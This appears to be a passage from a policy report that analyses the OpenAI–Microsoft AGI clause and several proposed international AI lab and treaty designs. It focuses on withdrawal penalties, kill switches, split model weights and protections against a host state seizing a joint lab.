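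OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). VentureBeat quoted OpenAI's explanation that AGI would be "excluded from IP [intellectual property] licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft." The nonprofit's stated mission was to make AGI benefit all of humanity, and the exclusion gave its board a way to withhold the most powerful systems from a single investor.

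The AGI clause did the opposite of a rising penalty, because it freed OpenAI from obligations once it achieved AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain by declaring AGI early, while Microsoft stood to gain by denying AGI even if it had arrived.

A release like this would be dangerous in a joint AI lab. In the six-stage example, a penalty of 50 offsets the gain from leaving at stage 6. If the penalty lapsed once certifiers confirmed that stage, leaving would bring 90, and both members would immediately try to leave. Even if certifiers mistakenly confirmed stage 6 when the project was only at stage 4, leaving would be worthwhile, because it would bring 50 without a penalty.

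OpenAI had reasons not to rush to declare that it had achieved artificial general intelligence. It relied on Microsoft for money and computing power, and could have lost much of both if Microsoft thought the declaration was false.

### The argument over who decides

When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, the companies added a second threshold, "sufficient AGI". The Decoder reports that Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board found that its AI could earn the maximum profits owed to investors. Microsoft's share of those profits was $92 billion at the time. The AI didn't have to earn the money first, but Microsoft had to approve the method for judging whether it could.

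The news site The Information revealed the profit test in December 2024. According to the summary Willison quotes, AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is the test of AGI itself in that account, but a separate threshold in The Decoder's later one.

The companies would have been judging a forecast of profit, although profit is easier to measure than intelligence. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's summary of a report by The Information. To decide that a model could earn $100 billion, someone would have had to predict its sales, its running costs and how soon rivals would copy it. Microsoft's right to approve the method gave it some protection against an optimistic forecast.

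Microsoft had less protection against a declaration of ordinary AGI. *OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence* (2025) reports that by mid-2025, OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent that could outperform an advanced human programmer. The contract required only that the board act in good faith. Microsoft could have sued, but a court would have had to decide whether excelling at programming counted as outperforming people at "most economically valuable work". Futurism reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had already dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

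Microsoft's contract with OpenAI reportedly barred it from developing its own AGI until 2030, so OpenAI might have cut Microsoft off while it was still forbidden to build a replacement. Nadella told the court in Musk's case that Microsoft had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire. If members of a joint AI lab accepted a ban on national projects, they would depend on the lab in the same way and would want firm guarantees of access to its results.

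### A panel and separate dates

The companies signed a non-binding memorandum in September 2025, which Microsoft (2025) announced in a short joint statement. The full agreement followed on 28 October. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The companies also stopped making all of Microsoft's rights depend on that one event:

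- Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI.
- It could use OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Its exclusive rights would last until AGI.
- OpenAI would share revenue with it until the panel verified AGI, although it could spread the payments over a longer period.

Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to limits on computing power, set well above what developers were then using to train leading models. The companies could measure computing power without agreeing on what counted as intelligence.

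The panel took the final decision away from OpenAI's board, but the companies did not say who would sit on it or what criteria it would use. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reports that Nadella and OpenAI's Sam Altman made clear in a joint podcast that they shared no definition of AGI or timeline for it. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, according to The Decoder.

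OpenAI had less to gain from a declaration under the October terms, because Microsoft would keep the models either way, but the gain was still large. OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its product revenue, so in a year with $100 billion in sales, a ruling twelve months earlier would have saved it about $20 billion. Both sides would have put heavy pressure on an outside panel, which would have had little written guidance to defend its decision.

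### Fixed dates replace the trigger

OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement on 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon. They said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved remained the same (OpenAI, 2026). On 27 April 2026 they amended the agreement and removed the AGI trigger.

The new terms, which OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft both published, compare with the October ones as follows:

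| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, but exclusive only until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not in the announcement |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until verified AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
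| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |
| OpenAI's sales through other cloud providers | Restricted | Allowed for all products, though they ship first on Microsoft's cloud |

OpenAI's payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), OpenAI also said it was winding down the transfer of frontier research methods, except for what Microsoft needed to sell products.

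With fixed dates, nobody has to certify AGI, but each company bears some risk over when it arrives. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2027, it must keep sharing revenue through 2030 unless it reaches the cap first. If AGI takes until 2035, Microsoft will have missed years of payments that the October terms would have covered.

The $38 billion cap on revenue-sharing payments limits what Microsoft can gain from OpenAI's success. Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) repeats the figure, which comes from a single unnamed source. If OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its sales, it would reach the cap after $190 billion of sales. The Information estimated that payments under the earlier deal would total up to $135 billion through 2030, so the cap could save OpenAI up to $97 billion.

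The cap, like a fixed penalty, is weak because it does not grow with the prize. An uncapped share of revenue would have grown, and accountants could have checked it without deciding whether a model was intelligent. Founders of a joint AI lab could also use revenue to measure commercial benefits, but it would be a poor measure of what a state gains from decisive capability, since a military lead may bring in no sales.

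### The clause as bargaining power

OpenAI may have gained more from the possibility of declaring AGI than it could have from doing so. Fortune (2025) notes that people saw the board's power to declare AGI as a possible way to end or change Microsoft's rights. Suppose Microsoft saw a 10% chance that a declaration would cost it $40 billion. It would have been willing to give up as much as $4 billion to remove the clause, even if it was sure OpenAI had not built AGI.

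Microsoft also had leverage, because its 2019 investment gave it an effective veto over major changes to OpenAI's structure. In 2025, OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, which pursues a public purpose as well as profit. Microsoft supported the change in the October deal and received a stake of roughly 27% and continued access to OpenAI's models after AGI. OpenAI's threat to withhold AGI probably helped it win Microsoft's support, though the published terms do not show how much each concession was worth.

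Microsoft had also shown that it could hire away OpenAI's staff. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, Microsoft prepared a new subsidiary over a weekend to employ him and his colleagues. GeekWire reports that Microsoft estimated the cost of absorbing the team at about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the shares they had been promised. A government trying to recruit a joint lab's scientists might face costs on that scale, but it could also appeal to their patriotism or restrict their travel.

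The best evidence that the clause still mattered in April 2026 is a quote in The Irish Times from a person familiar with Microsoft's position: "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." The same person said that Microsoft no longer had to fear OpenAI triggering the clause. On this reading, the clause worked well for OpenAI, which traded a right it had never used and might have struggled to defend in court for the freedom to sell through other cloud providers.

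But OpenAI had already given up much of that right in October, when it promised Microsoft access to models built after AGI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the immediate reason for the April talks was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud. Microsoft thought the plan might breach its contract with OpenAI and was reportedly considering legal action. OpenAI also wanted to prepare to go public, and a cap on its payments would make it more attractive to investors.

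Microsoft was becoming less dependent on OpenAI too. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) quotes analysts who point to Microsoft's work with OpenAI's rival Anthropic, a general shift towards using several suppliers, and regulators' concern about customer lock-in. By June, Microsoft was promoting its own frontier models (Sweezy, 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*). The companies might well have rewritten their contract in 2026 even if it had never mentioned AGI.

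A joint AI lab could openly use a capability threshold for bargaining by requiring its members to renegotiate when the lab reached it. That might let them correct a bad early estimate of the prize. It would work best while the members still needed each other's consent, as OpenAI and Microsoft did in 2025. At stage 6, a host state that could finish alone might use the talks to demand a larger share, and its partners would have little to offer it to stay.

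### Contract law and shares

OpenAI and Microsoft, two well-advised companies with billions of dollars at stake, tried a board's judgement, a profit forecast and an expert panel as triggers before they settled on dates. One contract cannot show how often capability triggers fail. But governments would face the same difficulty in defining AGI and the same conflict of interest over who certifies it.

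The way OpenAI and Microsoft resolved their dispute would work less well between states. The companies could negotiate knowing that a court might enforce whatever they signed. If OpenAI had declared AGI in bad faith, Microsoft could have sought damages, and OpenAI's customers, bank accounts and offices would still have been within the court's reach. A state that had just gained decisive capability could ignore a judgment, so its partners would have less reason to give up control today in exchange for promised payments through 2030.

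Microsoft also kept its shares in OpenAI when it gave up its exclusive licence. If OpenAI's value rises after it builds AGI, those shares should rise too, which makes the end of exclusivity easier to accept. The stake works like the shared prize in Tan's model of the race to AGI, except that company law protects it. Members of a joint AI lab could also own shares in its commercial arm, though these would not give them a stake in any military lead.

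## What draft treaties and lab designs say about leaving late

Unlike Microsoft, governments planning a joint AI lab can't rely on a court to enforce their agreement. Most published designs contain little about punishing a member that leaves, and are meant instead to limit what it could do afterwards.

### An American-led lab

Forethought has published one of the most concrete plans for a joint AI lab, though it calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, the other eight founders would hold 15% between them, and votes would be proportional to shares. Half of the lab's computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. Companies such as OpenAI,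 Anthropic or Google DeepMind would do the development work under contract.

The large American share gives the United States, the member best able to finish alone, more to gain by staying. Suppose nine founders split the 90 that a shared success was worth in the six-stage example. With equal shares, the United States would get 10 by staying and could expect 90 by leaving at stage 6, so the penalty for leaving would have to be at least 80. With 52% it would get 46.8, and a penalty of 43.2 would be enough. The other founders would average about 1.7 each, so even a 2% chance of winning alone would be worth more to them than their share. They would need other reasons to stay, such as protection or access to the models.

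Two technical measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once the lab has built AGI. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If it proved feasible, the lab would also encrypt its model weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require six of the nine founders (two thirds) to agree. If the American government seized the data centres on its territory, it would have only one part, while the other eight founders could still unlock the weights and carry on with the computing power outside the United States.

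Kill switches and split weights both make leaving less valuable, and neither depends on the leaver's willingness to pay a penalty. In the example with nine founders, no penalty would be needed if they cut America's chance of winning at stage 6 from 90% to below 47%. But the plain-English treaty at the end of Forethought's plan includes neither. It keeps the division of computing power, which on its own leaves the host with half the lab.

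### A treaty with no exit article

Forethought's draft treaty also has no article on withdrawal. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a member may leave a treaty with no withdrawal clause only if the parties intended to allow it, the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, or all the parties agree to let the member go (Finke, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, 2026).

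A state could also claim that circumstances had changed fundamentally, but only if the parties had not foreseen the change. That would be hard to argue about the arrival of AGI if the project was founded to build it. The United States has never ratified the convention, although it accepts much of it as customary law.

In theory the draft forbids a late exit, but it sets no notice period or agreed penalty, and it leaves open whether a partner that leaves keeps its shares. Shares matter because enforcing the treaty requires two thirds of the votes. With its 52%, the United States could block any action against itself, and could still do so after leaving if it kept those votes.

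The voting rule could let the United States amend the treaty alone. Companies may buy shares in the lab but cannot vote. If they bought all of the 23% that the draft sets aside for outside investors, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%, just over the two thirds needed for an amendment. Forethought's main proposal prevents this by also requiring the consent of two thirds of the founders for major decisions, but the draft treaty omits that condition.

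The draft is only an interim arrangement. Its members would agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when the lab had reached AGI. Partners would therefore join without knowing what they would receive if the project succeeded, which lowers the value of staying. By the time they negotiated their shares, the host might be strong enough to demand most of the prize in return for staying.

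### Why leaving Intelsat was different

Forethought took the idea of interim terms from Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to run a global satellite network. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could not fall below 50.5%. In return for this control, it promised to renegotiate later. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40%, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Waiting favoured the weaker partners because all sides had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. It would instead favour the strongest partner in an AI project if the first to hold the technology could keep extending its lead.

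Leaving Intelsat was easy, since the 1964 agreement let a member withdraw on three months' notice. The member had to pay what it already owed, plus a share of the future costs of contracts signed before it gave notice. The 1971 text, which Japan's space agency (JAXA) reproduces in *Article XVI*, kept voluntary withdrawal on three months' notice. Both agreements required a departing member to settle its accounts, but neither made it pay more if the network had become more valuable.

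Such mild terms were enough because a country had little to gain by leaving. A satellite network is more useful the more countries it connects, so a country that left lost connections and gained no power over those that stayed. In the early 1960s, European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. The Soviet Union launched one in 1971, but it remained small.

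Intelsat members that later wanted their own satellites didn't have to leave, because the permanent agreement included a procedure for setting up separate systems. Domestic and regional networks began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s and 1980s. A joint AI lab could not allow separate projects so freely, because one member's project might capture all the gains from transformative AI.

Forethought accepts that AGI would matter far more to armies than satellites did. Its study of Intelsat leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments on a member that had gained a decisive advantage. That question can't be settled from Intelsat's history, because no member could have gained such an advantage by leaving.

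### Leaving an agreement to halt development

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence built with today's methods could cause human extinction, have drafted much harsher terms. Their *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would halt frontier development instead of sharing it. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4, and keep any cluster of more than 16 advanced chips in a monitored facility.

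A member could leave if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it would have to give 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making machines or make them permanently unusable.

A state that had left would also still face what the draft calls protective actions. If there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence, other members could sabotage its work, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Except in an emergency, they would first try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Members would promise not to retaliate against a state that took such action within the rules.

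This is the closest any of the treaty drafts comes to a rising penalty, since the response grows more severe if a country that has left persists with dangerous work. But the severity would not follow a set schedule, and the response punishes the dangerous work rather than leaving. A country that left and built nothing dangerous would lose its chips but would not be attacked.

The temptation to leave should also grow more slowly under a halt, because no member has a nearly finished model to take with it and the draft restricts research that would make training cheaper. By contrast, a member that left a joint AI lab late would still have its staff and copied weights after giving up its chips. If it could obtain other chips, it might finish the model within the 12-month notice period.

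The weak point is that a departing government has to help disarm itself. A government determined to build superintelligence could announce its withdrawal and refuse to surrender anything. Its former partners would then have to choose between sanctions, which did not stop North Korea, and attacking a country that might have nuclear weapons. The draft itself cites North Korea as evidence that barriers to withdrawal are difficult to make work.

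One reader called the draft's withdrawal terms "undercooked" and asked why a superpower would give up power it could never take back. A co-author replied that they lacked expertise in this area and had little confidence in the exact terms, but expected other pressures to matter more. Countries inside the agreement would have chips to run existing models, while those outside would struggle to get chips or would risk having their projects disrupted. This would make both refusing to join and leaving look unattractive.

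That answer is good for a country that has to import its chips, but much weaker for the United States or China, whose cooperation the agreement depends on. It also assumes that leaders will still fear superintelligence. A new government that thought the danger was exaggerated would see a larger prize and less risk in pursuing it, and the agreement would have to deter that government too.

### How much notice to require

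Finke recommends only four months' notice for withdrawing from an agreement that limits the computing power used in training. The period is short in case a country outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could leave and respond before that country finished building one. If there were no such country, Finke would prefer to have no withdrawal clause.

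Finke's draft sets four months' notice so that a member can leave before an outsider overtakes it, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft sets 12 months so that the remaining members have time to disarm the one leaving. In a joint AI lab, a long notice period could help the departing member. Unless the lab closed its systems to that member on the first day, the member's staff would have months of permitted access in which to copy what they needed.

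Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, one of the agreements Finke surveys, a member that gives notice while it is fighting a war remains bound until the war ends. The founders of a joint AI lab could similarly let members leave in the early stages and suspend that right once the lab passed an agreed threshold. The suspension wouldn't affect members that left early for ordinary political reasons. But a legal ban alone wouldn't stop a member from leaving late, and members might rush to leave just before it took effect. No state with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty, so the rule has never applied to a government with a decisive weapon.

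### Shareholders as a defence against seizure

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a company in place of a joint AI lab. People, companies and governments worldwide could buy shares, including governments that are rivals of the host country. A single foreign country might be allowed to own up to 20%. The host, probably the United States, would regulate the company and promise not to nationalise it or force foreigners to sell.

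For most participants, leaving would then mean selling their shares. They would receive money but no model weights, and would have no trained staff to recall. Their departure would therefore hardly affect the race, and almost all the danger of a late exit would come from the host.

Bostrom expects wide ownership to make the host country hesitate to seize the company. If its politicians, business leaders and pension savers all owned shares, they would lose money in a seizure and would have reason to oppose it. Mining and oil companies do the same when they make powerful local families co-owners of a project. The protection would grow as the company approached AGI and its shares became more valuable, much like a penalty that rises without anyone having to certify progress.

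The host could avoid much of that opposition by taking only the foreigners' shares. If foreigners owned 30% of a company worth 1,000, the government could seize holdings worth 300 without costing its own citizens anything, and might even share the proceeds with them. It could also leave every share in private hands and order the company to keep its best models for national use. Foreign investors would still receive dividends but would lose their influence over a decisive capability.

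Bostrom argues that American law protects property better than it protects treaties. Congress can override a treaty, including any exit penalty written into it, by passing a later law, and foreign partners then have no remedy in American courts. But the US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, and foreign owners can sue for that compensation.

One of Bostrom's own examples shows the limits of compensation. The United States guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux in an 1868 treaty, then seized the land in 1876–77 after prospectors found gold there. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the Sioux were owed about $100 million, which they have refused because they want the land. Investors in an AI company could likewise win in court long after the host had secured its lead, and a government with decisive capability could easily afford to pay them.

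Bostrom suggests placing data centres and copies of the weights in several countries, rather than relying on shares alone. He also concedes that an AI company might be more tempting to nationalise than an arms manufacturer, because it could make enormous profits while employing few people and putting many others out of work.

### The designs compared

| Design | Penalty for leaving | Does the penalty change with progress? | What limits the gain from leaving |
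|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's lab | None specified; a former member that trained frontier models without permission could lose AI trade | No | Kill switches, split weights and data centres in several countries, but only the last is in the draft treaty |
| Intelsat, 1964 and 1971 | Settlement of debts and existing commitments | No | A network is worth little to a member on its own |
| The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's halt | Loss of large chip clusters; attack if the leaver pursues superintelligence | Responses escalate, but not on a schedule | No shared frontier model to take, and few chips left to train one |
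| Finke's computing limit | Mainly damage to reputation | No | Little, apart from four months' notice |
| Bostrom's company | Lost share value and compensation owed by a host that seizes it | Yes, as the share price rises | Investors hold no weights; assets are spread across countries |

None of these designs contains a fixed sum for leaving, or a penalty that rises with the lab's measured progress.

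### If the host seizes the lab anyway

A host controls the land, the police and the power supply, so its partners need protections that work without its help. An ordinary kill switch might not work if it waited for a signal from abroad, because the host could cut the data centre's outside connections before announcing a seizure.

Bostrom's version avoids that problem by reversing the signal. Each partner country would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. Cutting the connections would shut them down. The founders could also set the threshold low enough that one nervous or greedy partner couldn't stop the lab alone. If all nine of Forethought's founders had keys and the data centres needed four valid messages, six founders would have to stop sending messages to shut them down. But a low threshold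 also makes a seizure easier, because the United States would need only three other founders to keep the data centres running.

The host could still try to replace the parts that checked the messages. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* mentions stronger options that are not in its main terms. Manufacturers could build a lock into every new AI chip, so that the chip would stop working unless several countries kept renewing its licence. The American and Chinese governments could also install switches that could permanently destroy each other's chips.

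Permanent damage would deter a seizure better than a temporary shutdown because the host would need replacements. Building a new data centre would take at least four months at the record pace Finke cites, and 12 months at the fastest pace planned for the very largest ones. But the United States has many commercial data centres that a joint lab wouldn't own. Unless their chips had the same locks, the government could move the work there within days or weeks.

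Split weights have a different weakness, because the lab must unlock a model to train or run it. A host that seized the machines while the model was running might get a usable copy, unless the chips kept the weights encrypted. The partners could unlock the weights only in countries with little chance of finishing the project alone. That would slow the work, and the host would probably object to paying for half the computing power and never having the best model on its territory.

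Moving the data centres to a third country gives the host temptations of its own. A small state with no AI industry might gain little by keeping them, but it could sell access to the highest bidder or give in to a threat from a powerful neighbour. Spreading the machines across several countries reduces this danger but makes large training runs harder, because the chips in a run have to exchange data constantly.

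Preparations for a seizure would probably leave traces. Aarne and Petrie expect governments that rely on hardware controls to have their intelligence agencies look for attempts to bypass them. Agencies might notice AI researchers who suddenly changed their routines, unexplained buildings on satellite images, or companies that appeared to be fronts. Early warning would help the partners only if they could act on it before the host seized the lab. If the host learned that they were about to shut the lab down, it might seize it sooner.

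The designs' safeguards are weakest for staff. Forethought's lab would hire existing companies, and the three it names have most of their researchers in the United States or Britain. If the American government seized the lab, it could probably keep many of those researchers at work. With enough chips, they could train a similar model, so locking up the weights might delay a country that leaves late by no more than the length of a training run.

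The draft halt treaty comes closest to addressing this problem. Its members would interview researchers who had worked in restricted fields, track their jobs and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The draft estimates that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. The partners in a joint AI lab could watch a group that small and base some of those researchers outside the host country. They could also offer asylum and good jobs to those who refused to work for a seized lab. Researchers who accepted would reduce the host's chance of finishing first, but only if they could leave the country.
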